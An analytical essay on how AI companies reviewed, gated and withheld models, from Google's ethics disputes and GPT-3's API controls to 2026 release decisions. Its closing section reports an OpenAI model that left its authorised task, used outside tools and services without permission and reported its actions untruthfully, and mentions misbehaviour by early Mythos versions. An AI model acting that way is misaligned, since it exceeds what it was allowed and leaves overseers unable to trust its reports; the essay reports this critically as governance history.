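Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, told staff that the paper fell short of Google's standard. He said she had shared it only a day before the deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks (AI News, 2021). A group of dissenting employees said that Google's internal process had initially approved the paper, Information Age reported. Dean acknowledged the approval but objected that it came before the reviewers gave their feedback.

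The two sides also disagree about how Gebru left. She had set conditions for taking her name off the paper, and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. According to Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, Google treated this as a resignation and ended her employment at once, citing an email she had sent to colleagues. Gebru said she hadn't resigned and that Google had fired her. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that more than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

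Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), a Reuters story by Dave and Dastin, gave reason to doubt that late submission fully explained Google's objection, though lateness would be a reasonable objection at most companies. Google had begun a further review of papers on sensitive topics that year, and in at least three cases had asked authors not to present its technology in a negative light. One manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone". A reviewer who enforces a positive tone protects the company's reputation, which may conflict with protecting the public.

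Google later changed its research review to make it more consistent and transparent. It attributed the change to the departure of "a prominent researcher", whom it didn't name.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review advanced models before release. Microsoft said in a policy document for the British government's 2023 AI summit that the two companies had defined capability thresholds that would trigger a review. Staff then documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including any results from red teaming and outside tests. Microsoft did its own further review once it had built the model into a product.

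On paper this was closer to a frontier safety framework than anything else at either company, because a model's abilities determined whether a review took place. But Microsoft didn't disclose the thresholds, or what would happen if one company went ahead without the other's agreement.

In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified in 2026 that the safety board hadn't yet evaluated the model, according to NeuronFeed. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to a New Yorker investigation described in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. A Microsoft spokesman told the New York Times in 2024 that the tests hadn't used any OpenAI model. After publication, he corrected himself, saying that Bing had run a small test that included results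 from an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had approved it only afterwards.

In the winter of 2022, Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but one of the directors, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, adds that Altman hadn't told the directors about the India test either. That test was one of the warning signs that led them to dismiss him in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

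Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described another incident in a deposition that a court heard in May 2026. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the safety board. Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, gave her a different account when she checked with him, and she then made sure the model went through the board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she answered "No" when asked whether Altman had told the truth. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Altman, speaking about his honesty in general rather than about Murati's account, testified that he believed he was trustworthy but was sure there had been times in his life when he hadn't told the truth.

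Some caution is reasonable because the testimony comes from a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, and Murati now runs a competitor too. Still, Microsoft eventually confirmed the India test. If Murati's account is right, the model was reviewed only because she didn't rely on the chief executive's word.

### What gave reviewers influence?

Interviews with people who did this work suggest that their influence depended heavily on their managers. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many said their companies acted mainly in response to outside pressure, such as bad press, and left the work to motivated individuals whose performance targets didn't reward it. The practitioners wanted support from senior leaders and a fixed place for ethics in the normal product development process.

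Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found similar problems in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, based on interviews with 25 people. Interviewees struggled to get attention for ethics when everyone else was working towards a launch, and found it hard to express their concerns in the metrics their companies used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they needed for their work. Raising a problem could be personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups. Both samples are small, and people who agree to such interviews may be more frustrated than their colleagues, but Gebru's experience is consistent with what the interviewees described.

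Microsoft's rules met some of these needs because employees had to report sensitive projects whether or not their managers cared about ethics. But such a rule doesn't protect the team that enforces it. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI. OpenAI closed two safety teams in 2024: Superalignment, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and Campbell's AGI readiness team.

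### Did the reviews restrain anyone?

Microsoft and Google turned down paying customers, and Microsoft withdrew features it was already selling, so the reviews were more than a formality. But the companies chose which cases to publicise, and outsiders can't tell how many similar projects their reviewers approved.

The known refusals also concerned products that neither company depended on. Microsoft hoped to use GPT-4 to challenge Google in search, and it ran a test without waiting for approval. This is only one incident, but it is what we would expect if executives resist a refusal more when they could lose a market than when they would lose a contract. Reviewers are also limited by the principles they apply. After Google deleted its list of excluded applications in 2025, its reviewers could no longer cite that list against a weapons project.

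Much of this review process reappears in frontier safety frameworks. According to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Microsoft was still running both its sensitive-use reviews and a deployment safety process in 2025. Under a plan that OpenAI published in December 2023, advisers inside the company would assess each safety report before passing it on to senior managers and the directors. Tong, in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*, reported that executives would still decide whether to release a model, but that the directors could overrule them. That power is a real addition, since senior executives had made the final decision at Microsoft and Google. It works only if the directors know what is happening, and in 2022 Altman hadn't told OpenAI's directors about the India test.

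## What did developers control by offering models only through an API?

The internal reviewers at Microsoft and Google mostly reviewed products before launch. A developer that offers a model only through an API can keep reviewing it after launch, because every request goes through the developer's servers. OpenAI began offering GPT-3 this way in June 2020. The largest version had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. But OpenAI could not control other groups that trained similar models, and by the end of 2022 several of them had released the weights of their models.

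### How OpenAI screened GPT-3's users

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. The income would pay for its research. Very large models were expensive and hard to run, so smaller companies would find an API easier to use. OpenAI could also respond to misuse.

OpenAI's API began as a private trial with a waiting list. Anyone building an application on it also had to pass a review before the application went live. Reviewers asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and how its developer planned to deal with misuse. They worried most about applications that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. Shevlane (2022) explains in *Structured Access* that a chatbot that answered only mathematical questions would probably pass, but that OpenAI wanted to avoid chatbots that would discuss anything.

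A developer could try to build the mathematical chatbot with only a prompt, the text that a user gives a model to continue. The prompt would contain a few mathematical questions with their answers, a question about an American election with a polite refusal, and then the user's question. The model might then continue the pattern. OpenAI could check automatically that the application kept using the same prompt, and its staff sometimes tested a finished application by logging in as ordinary users.

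Each customer had a quota, which limited how much text a spammer could produce and made it harder to copy GPT-3 by training another model on its output. OpenAI also offered developers free tools for filtering harmful text. One employee told Shevlane that the company assumed developers were "well-intentioned but lazy" and would use safety tools that made their work easier.

By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for people to read. OpenAI therefore built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to look for content such as political propaganda. Even a good classifier leaves people a lot to check. If the average text is 150 words long, 4.5 billion words make 30 million texts, and a classifier that wrongly flags one in a thousand would raise 30,000 false alarms a day. At a minute each, checking them would take more than 60 people working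 eight-hour days.

The table shows where OpenAI was most likely to catch different kinds of misuse, and how each might still get through.

| Misuse | Where OpenAI could catch it | How it might get through |
|---|---|---|
| An application for sending spam | Review before launch, then quotas | The developer describes it as marketing software |
| Hateful or sexual text from an approved application | Content filter, then monitoring | The developer doesn't use the filter, and no classifier covers the subject |
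| Political propaganda | Monitoring | The user writes a little at a time and avoids obviously political words |
| Articles passed off as a person's work | Probably nowhere | The text itself looks harmless |
| Training a rival model on GPT-3's output | Quotas | A very large customer hides what it is doing |

Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, showed how easily GPT-3 articles passed off as human writing could get through. He had no access to the model in the summer of 2020, so a doctoral student ran his prompts for him. He posted about one self-help article a day for two weeks, then stopped by choice. One reached the top of Hacker News, a popular forum for programmers. Porr told Shevlane that the deception depended on where he posted the articles, so nothing in the text itself would have revealed it.

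### Two enforcement cases

OpenAI's power to withdraw the model was most visible in its dealings with AI Dungeon, a game in which GPT-3 continued stories that players began. In 2021 some players generated sexual stories involving children. OpenAI said it had discovered this through its new monitoring system, according to a Wired report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* gives a different account, in which the game's makers noticed players publishing such stories and started the discussions with OpenAI.

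The game's makers then had to either quickly build their own filter or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked topics such as fantasy violence. They feared OpenAI would otherwise shut them down. Their rushed filter flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", and they banned some players by mistake. To comply with OpenAI's policy, staff also read players' private stories until August 2021. It later turned out that both the game's own training data and OpenAI's base model contained unsafe material, so the company had banned some players for text the model wrote.

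Monitoring created a further privacy problem. In May 2021 someone posted roughly 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon players' stories on 4chan, an anonymous forum. OpenAI traced the leak to a contractor labelling text to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children. AI Dungeon said OpenAI had shared the stories without its knowledge or permission.

A few months later OpenAI cut off Project December, a service that the game designer Jason Rohrer had started with a borrowed login. Users could customise their own chatbots, and one man modelled his on his dead fiancée. NDTV reports that OpenAI told Rohrer to restrict the service and add an automated monitoring tool, and withdrew access when he refused to add the tool. In both cases OpenAI alone decided what was acceptable, and its customers could do little except comply or find another model.

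### Structured access

Shevlane called this kind of arrangement structured access. He argued that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use without having a copy. Debate about publication had mostly concerned which information to withhold. Withholding part of a model works badly, because a developer can rarely remove a part that has only harmful uses. Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot prone to offensive replies, without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could either get no text or find substitute code online and use the full model.

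Structured access requires controls on who may use a model and for what purpose. These can be technical, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data, or procedural, such as turning away customers who want medical diagnoses. Structured access also requires controls that stop people from altering or rebuilding the model to escape those restrictions. A laboratory that prints DNA to order has similar control because it can screen each order and keep the printer. Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as an example of structured access because anyone could alter a version once OpenAI had published its weights.

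Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) placed API access on a scale of six levels. Solaiman had led OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2 and later joined Hugging Face.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, though they may know that the model exists | DeepMind's language model Gopher |
| Staged release | Use each version as the developer releases it | GPT-2 |
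| Hosted access | Type requests into a website or app | The image generator Midjourney |
| API access | Build software on the model and sometimes fine-tune it | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model, but not get every component, such as the training data | Meta's language model OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Download everything, including the training data | The language models GPT-J and BLOOM |

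More open releases let outsiders study a model more thoroughly but make it harder for the developer to prevent misuse. Solaiman found that large companies had moved towards more closed releases since GPT-2, while most of the very open models came from groups founded to promote openness.

### What OpenAI learned from misuse

By March 2022, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). It had prepared mainly for misleading political content and malicious software written with Codex, its programming model. It also found people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies, which had featured much less in its early risk assessments.

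As an early safeguard, OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because past propaganda campaigns had involved long misleading articles. In a pilot study, the limits had little effect on how often people broke OpenAI's rules. The company came to believe that short posts, which can make misleading content look popular, might be the greater risk.

This is better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2, when it had to search public forums for signs of misuse. But it covers only the misuse that OpenAI detected. A careful propagandist may look like any other customer and be harder to recognise than someone advertising a fake cure, so the evidence can't show that propaganda was rare. OpenAI also gave no breakdown of the cases, though it said it was exploring ways to share statistics. Shevlane suggested publishing how much of GPT-3's use went to each purpose, so that social scientists could study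 its actual effects.

### Why OpenAI preferred iterative deployment

Iterative deployment applies the same idea to every release. The developer assesses a model's risks, gives it to a small group, studies how they use it, revises the rules and admits more people. OpenAI (2021) ended GPT-3's waiting list in November 2021, citing better safeguards. It also prohibited adult content, because its system could not reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones. DALL·E 2 spread much faster, from 200 trusted users in March 2022 to more than 1.5 million users by September (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022).

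OpenAI came to prefer offering a model through an API to withholding it for a long time, because an API let the company learn about misuse it hadn't predicted while it could still intervene. An API also brings in money in the meantime. In 2021 Altman rejected the idea of building a very powerful system in isolation and releasing it once its makers were certain it was safe. In 2026 he called iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI had worked out, and argued that society needs time to adjust to each new level of ability.

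Learning from how people use a model is a sensible way to deal with spam, because a few weeks of spam do limited damage, but the first clear case of a model helping someone make a biological weapon could be a catastrophe. Banning the user would not take back what they had learned. OpenAI did assess risks before each release, but in its 2022 account it named no result that would have stopped a release.

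### The joint best practices of June 2022

API rules protect the public only if every company with a comparable model has them. Two other companies that sold access to language models, Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel, had already adopted rules much like OpenAI's. (Shevlane noticed that AI21's terms of use often linked its own name to the OpenAI Charter, apparently by mistake.) The three companies then published joint recommendations, which appear in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) under three headings:

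- Prohibit misuse: publish rules against harms such as spam and fraud, ban high-risk uses such as classifying people by protected characteristics, and enforce the rules through measures such as rate limits, filters, monitoring and review of applications.
- Mitigate unintentional harm: evaluate models comprehensively, reduce bias in the training data, train models to behave more safely, and document weaknesses such as a tendency to write insecure code.
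- Thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders: build diverse teams, publish lessons about safety and misuse, and treat workers well, for instance by letting people who label text opt out of a task.

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft provided statements of support. So did John Bansemer of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, and Percy Liang of Stanford, who had just proposed a review board for access to models. Liang praised the companies for taking a first step but wanted academics and civil society to help write more detailed norms.

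The recommendations called for a company to evaluate its model but set no thresholds, so it could release the model whatever the result. The three companies did not specify how well a filter or monitoring system should work, appointed nobody to check, and attached no penalty to ignoring the advice. They had also based the recommendations on their own experience of running APIs, so they probably had to change little to follow them.

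### The case against API-only access

Critics objected that this arrangement gives a few companies too much power. Solaiman pointed out that large AI companies are often in Western countries but serve users worldwide, who may have different views on what a model should refuse to write. Shevlane accepted that developers might make bad decisions or put their own profits first. But he doubted that publishing weights spreads power, because it lets people use a model without giving them any say in how others use it. For example, making surveillance software free to download doesn't enable employees to monitor their boss.

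Shevlane's solution was for governments or independent bodies to set rules on access, much as governments forbid shops from selling alcohol to children. This is a good solution in principle, but OpenAI was still writing its own rules in 2022.

API access had mixed effects on research. Academics tested GPT-3's mathematical ability and truthfulness and found that it reproduced prejudice against Muslims. Outside users also got better computer code from it than OpenAI's staff had. But quotas restricted experiments, and researchers could not inspect the model's internal workings, alter it except by fine-tuning, or study earlier versions from its training. They also couldn't search the training data, so they often couldn't tell whether GPT-3 had solved a problem or copied the answer. Shevlane thought OpenAI could ease some of these limits without releasing the model, for example by running outsiders'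 analysis tools on its own servers.

The most cynical interpretation is that OpenAI used safety to justify a business decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted that OpenAI, which had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse, now wanted to sell one. Three months later, OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. Keeping the weights secret is weak evidence of either motive, safety or profit, as is OpenAI's later silence about GPT-4's size.

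OpenAI turned away some customers, which suggests that it took the rules seriously. But after discouraging other companies from building open-ended chatbots, it released its own, ChatGPT, in November 2022. It could argue that its safeguards had improved by then, but a company that writes its own rules can relax them whenever it chooses.

### Models that anyone could download

OpenAI's controls on GPT-3 depended on users having no comparable model to turn to. The main obstacle to building one was the computing power required, which Shevlane called a compute moat. An OpenAI employee told him that the moat was "tiny" and would last a year at best. Connor Leahy, who had decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2, now helped lead EleutherAI, a volunteer group that wanted to give researchers an open version of GPT-3. He believed researchers needed to understand such models before more dangerous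 ones arrived.

Google lent EleutherAI computing power, but not enough to train a model the size of GPT-3. CoreWeave, a cloud company, then agreed to buy chips for the project in exchange for technical advice, but a global shortage delayed the chips. EleutherAI released a model with 6 billion parameters in the summer of 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022. The larger model was about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

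Organisations with more resources soon offered large models for download. In May 2022, almost two years after the API opened, Meta let researchers download OPT-175B, which had as many parameters as GPT-3. More than 1,000 researchers in the BigScience project built BLOOM, a multilingual model that anyone could download under a licence forbidding certain uses. Solaiman notes that such licences are hard to enforce, because the owner can't fully monitor what people do with their copies, and legal action takes time and money.

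Stability AI planned to offer hosted access to Stable Diffusion before releasing its weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. The model came with a similar licence and a filter that mainly blocked sexual images, but anyone with the weights could disable the filter.

For a while, the size of the largest language models still limited who could run them. Leahy estimated that running one as large as GPT-3 required hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. This limit mattered less as smaller models improved. Fortune reports that Chub, an uncensored role-play service, built its chat system on Llama 2, whose weights Meta released in 2023. The service's scenarios included sexual ones involving minors, the kind of content that OpenAI had made AI Dungeon block two years earlier.

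### What access control does in 2026

The best open-weight models are now some months behind the best closed ones. A developer that blocks a dangerous use through its API can therefore delay that use, but usually not for long. The value of the delay depends on what others can do in the meantime.

Suppose an open model matches a closed one after eight months. That delay is long enough if defenders can use the closed model to find and repair the most serious software flaws in three months, but it is less than a seventh of what they need if preparing for a new kind of biological weapon takes five years. Altman makes a similar distinction in his 2026 principles. He calls for using new models quickly to secure important software, but also for broad defences, beyond what any AI company could provide alone, against engineered pathogens.

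A developer can also monitor how people try to misuse its newest model and warn banks, hospitals or software companies what to expect once an open model has the same capabilities.

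## Which models did developers hold back in 2021 and 2022, and why?

While OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, Google and DeepMind published papers on equally impressive models that almost nobody outside the two companies could use. They announced seven well-known models of this kind between May 2021 and June 2022. OpenAI limited its image generator DALL·E 2 to a small preview, and Anthropic trained the first version of Claude without announcing it. Much of this restraint ended within four months of ChatGPT's launch.

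| Model | Announced | Reason the developer gave | Who could use it at first | Later release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google), a chatbot | May 2021 | Risk of biased, hateful or misleading answers | Google staff, then small public demos from August 2022 | In Bard, March 2023 |
| Gopher (DeepMind), a language model | December 2021 | For research only until someone did more work on safety and fairness | DeepMind staff | None |
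| Chinchilla (DeepMind), a language model | March 2022 | As for Gopher | DeepMind staff | None |
| PaLM (Google), a language model | April 2022 | Each application needed its own risk assessment | Google staff | API preview, March 2023 |
| DALL·E 2 (OpenAI), an image generator | April 2022 | To learn about misuse and limits first | 200 trusted users | Open to all, September 2022 |
| Flamingo (DeepMind), which answers questions about images | April 2022 | As for Gopher | DeepMind staff | None |
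| Imagen (Google), an image generator | May 2022 | Misuse, and bias in the data and the pictures | Google staff, then limited demos from late 2022 | Preview for business customers, May 2023 |
| Parti (Google), an image generator | June 2022 | Bias and misuse called for more safeguards | Google staff | None |
| Claude (Anthropic), a chatbot | Not announced; trained in spring 2022 | Safety research came first; later, fear of starting a race | Anthropic staff, then selected testers | March 2023 |

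The reasons given for withholding PaLM and DeepMind's models are warnings about how to use them, and don't explain why outside researchers couldn't have them.

Keeping a model private also did little to slow competitors if the developer published what it had learned. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about as much computing power as Gopher, but gave it a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text, and Chinchilla did better on almost every test. Because DeepMind published these results, any rival could divide its own computing power between parameters and text the same way, as Meta did for its LLaMA models a year later.

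### Imagen and its training data

Google's Imagen team gave the fullest explanation. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) said they decided not to release the code or a public demo partly because people could deliberately misuse image generators, for example for harassment or misinformation, and because the generators could exclude or stereotype people. Most of their argument was about data.

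The Imagen team trained the model on roughly 860 million captioned images, about 460 million from Google's internal collections and 400 million from LAION-400M, a public dataset collected from the web. The team filtered pornography and toxic language out of only part of this data. Outside researchers had audited LAION-400M and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and the team cited this audit in judging Imagen unsuitable for public use "at this time". Imagen also relied on a language model to interpret requests, which was trained on unfiltered web text with its own biases.

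The team then looked for the same problems in Imagen's pictures. In a small internal assessment, Imagen tended to give people lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. It also drew people badly. When raters had to choose whether a real photograph or Imagen's picture looked more realistic, they chose Imagen's about 39% of the time, and about 44% when the researchers left out images of people. (At 50%, the raters would have had no preference.)

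Saharia and colleagues linked a known fault in the data to a fault in the output, and gave both as reasons for withholding Imagen. Their reasoning was better than OpenAI's for GPT-2 in February 2019. But they published no measurements of bias and left a thorough study to future work, so nobody could tell how much Imagen had to improve before Google would release it. They also announced a model trained on the data despite knowing about the audit, which had appeared seven months earlier.

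Outsiders could check only part of the Imagen team's argument, because they could search LAION-400M but not Google's internal images. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a study of hateful content in datasets like LAION-400M, reproduces Imagen's statement in a figure on how Google "(non)declares" its training data. Later findings supported the team's caution about LAION. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a larger successor to LAION-400M.

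### Claude and the race Anthropic feared

Anthropic held Claude back because it wanted to be careful about demonstrating the most advanced abilities, even without publishing the methods behind them. The decision had nothing to do with faults in the model. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six days before Claude's release, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of deploying it publicly. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

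Dario Amodei later told a podcast that Anthropic had worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reports. Anthropic felt free to join once another company had started the race. Amodei thought "probably the world gained a few months". He also called the decision to hold back very expensive, because Anthropic had probably given up the lead in the consumer market.

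In *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), an excerpt from a profile of the company, Amodei compares his choice to a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the earlier example of two companies tempted to cut corners. The comparison fits, except that Anthropic's rivals didn't know it was holding anything back, so they could hardly have reciprocated.

The two accounts are compatible, but Anthropic gave both after ChatGPT had become a success, when having waited made the company look capable and responsible. An internal memo from summer 2022 would be better evidence. Other developers could still learn a good deal about Anthropic's methods without seeing Claude, because in April 2022 the company published a paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant with human feedback.

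### Galactica lasts three days

Meta released its language model Galactica with a public demo on 15 November 2022 instead of holding it back, and took the demo down two days later. The model was trained on 48 million scientific papers and other texts, and Meta presented it as a tool for summarising research, solving mathematical problems and writing scientific articles. Users soon got it to invent papers, credit them to real scientists and write a confidently worded article on the history of bears in space.

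Withdrawing the Galactica demo protected Meta's reputation more than it protected the public, because Meta left the model's weights online. The withdrawal reduced casual misuse, since most people can't run a large model themselves, but someone who wanted to produce fake papers in bulk could still download the weights.

OpenAI released ChatGPT 13 days after Meta took down its Galactica demo. ChatGPT also invented references, but OpenAI kept it online. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse some requests and admit some mistakes, and called it a research preview. Meta had advertised Galactica to scientists, who need references to be real. Invented references could therefore embarrass Meta much more than OpenAI.

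### What ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its launch on 30 November 2022. Rivals responded quickly:

- 21 December 2022: The New York Times reports that Google's management has declared a "code red".
- 6 February 2023: Google announces Bard, a chatbot based on a smaller version of LaMDA, and gives it to trusted testers.
- 7 February: Microsoft adds a chatbot to Bing, and the Chinese search company Baidu confirms plans for one of its own.
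- 24 February: Meta offers the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. Someone leaks them about a week later.
- 14 March: Anthropic releases Claude, Google offers selected developers an API for PaLM, and OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 16 March: Baidu presents its chatbot, Ernie Bot.
- 21 March: Google opens Bard to the public in the United States and Britain.

Google had kept LaMDA from the public for most of the 18 months before ChatGPT's release, but it opened Bard less than four months after that release. According to the New York Times, an internal presentation in January 2023 proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept and to speed up its reviews. The newspaper also reported that two Google reviewers recommended against releasing Bard that March, and that the head of their group removed the recommendation from their document. She said she had corrected inaccurate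 assumptions and added more risks, and that the reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead.

Google's fear of embarrassment turned out to be justified. Its first advertisement for Bard contained an error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. But Google went ahead with the launch, presumably because it now thought waiting was worse.

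### Safety, or something else?

A company that holds back a model for safety should be able to name the fault and what would fix it, and it should keep waiting even if a rival launches first. The Imagen team meets the first requirement. Google as a whole does badly on the second, because it released a chatbot based on LaMDA after ChatGPT's success, which had not made LaMDA's answers more accurate. A defender could reply that a small, slightly safer chatbot does less additional harm once millions of people already use another. To tell whether that was Google's reasoning, we would need LaMDA's test results from before and after November 2022, and the standard it had to meet each time.

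Concern for its reputation better explains Google's timing. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean had told staff that Google risked far more than a start-up if its chatbot gave wrong answers. Google became bolder once the public had grown used to chatbots making mistakes, as we would expect if reputation was its main motive.

Developers may also have held models back because they were expensive to run. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Google chose a smaller version of LaMDA for Bard partly because it needed much less computing power and could serve more people. A company worried mainly about cost would release a model when it became cheaper to run, whatever its rivals did. It would also have little reason to refuse outside researchers who offered to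 pay for their own computers.

Critics have also suspected Google of protecting its search business, which brought in more than half of Alphabet's revenue in 2022. A chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements. But this doesn't explain why Google held back Imagen or Parti, because few people click on advertisements while looking for the kind of pictures these models generate. Internal forecasts of lost advertising revenue would be good evidence for this motive, especially if executives discussed them when deciding about LaMDA but not Imagen.

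Finally, the models may not have been good enough to sell. Imagen had trouble drawing people, which any customer would notice. If quality was the obstacle, we would expect a company to release its model after fixing such defects, even if hidden biases remained. Motives can overlap, since a model that draws mostly light-skinned people is both unfair and a worse product.

Anthropic had no search business to protect and little public reputation to lose, which makes its safety explanation more believable than Google's. But it was also a young company with few staff to run a consumer product. Its mid-2022 estimates of launch costs and user numbers would help show how much it thought it was giving up by not launching.

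### Did waiting achieve anything?

Amodei's estimate that the world gained a few months is plausible. If Anthropic had launched Claude on 1 July 2022, it would have come out five months before ChatGPT. If that launch had a 60% chance of setting off the same rush that ChatGPT did, waiting delayed the rush by three months on average. Those months may have mattered more than most, because OpenAI might have cut short its half-year of testing GPT-4 if Google and Anthropic had already been selling chatbots.

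Anthropic also used the time to develop Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. It had published the method by December 2022. The work would probably have taken longer if the company had also been serving paying customers.

The case against withholding is easier to make for image generators. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, also trained on LAION data, three months after Google announced Imagen. By October, *DiffusionDB* (2022) was collecting images that people made with it on the chat service Discord. *Exploring Social Bias in Downstream Applications of Text-to-Image Foundation Models* (Saravanan, Kocielnik et al., 2023) later found significant racial and gender biases when people used Stable Diffusion to edit or classify images. Withholding Imagen kept Google from being associated with these harms but didn't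 prevent them. It also kept outside researchers from studying Imagen's bias as they could Stable Diffusion's.

A company that withholds a model can lose researchers as well as customers. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on LaMDA, left Google in 2021 after it refused to release their chatbot. They founded Character.AI, which released its own chatbot to the public in September 2022. If only careful companies wait, a less careful one decides when the public first gets to use the technology, and with what safeguards.

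Critics of Anthropic add that a secret model can still speed up competitors if they hear about it. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, an essay on a later model, warns that people use "race dynamics" to cover several mechanisms. A launch might prove that customers want a product, reveal that something is technically possible, or take business that a rival then tries to win back. By keeping Claude private, Anthropic almost completely avoided proving demand or taking rivals' business, but rumours and published papers could still reveal what was technically possible.

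Anthropic probably gained a little useful time, while Google's restraint with Imagen probably had very little effect outside Google. A company can delay a rush if its rivals haven't yet seen what customers want, but it can do much less once someone else is ready to release a similar model.

### Two decisions in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model again in 2026, this time with frontier safety frameworks in place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, explains that early signs during training made the company worry about the model's abilities. Anthropic therefore spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before its staff began using it widely on 24 February, the first time it had done such a review. The company then found that Mythos could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

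Anthropic tested whether its models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the company's previous best model, according to *Overview*, a summary of the system card. Outside groups, including government bodies, tested Mythos for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Anthropic then gave access to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity.

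Developers initially kept most of the models in the table above from all public use, though Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* called Claude Mythos the first such model since GPT-2. The amount of evidence published about Mythos was new. In 2022 Anthropic hadn't told the public that Claude existed, but it published more than 200 pages on Mythos while most people couldn't use it, including details of misbehaviour by early versions and problems with Anthropic's own safety processes.

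The delay also had a clearer purpose than in 2022, because Anthropic's partners could use Mythos to fix the flaws before attackers had a similar tool. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its actions truthfully (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Gangwar (2026),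 in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that it used outside tools and services in ways nobody had asked for, without seeking permission.

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the model's unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an agent that doesn't give up easily, but one that keeps going when it should stop and ask can do a lot of damage.

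OpenAI disclosed less than Anthropic had. Jain named the failings, but an outsider can't tell from "the bar" how truthful or obedient a model has to be. OpenAI may also have had other motives, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Still, by naming the tests its model failed, OpenAI gave critics something to ask about when it released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

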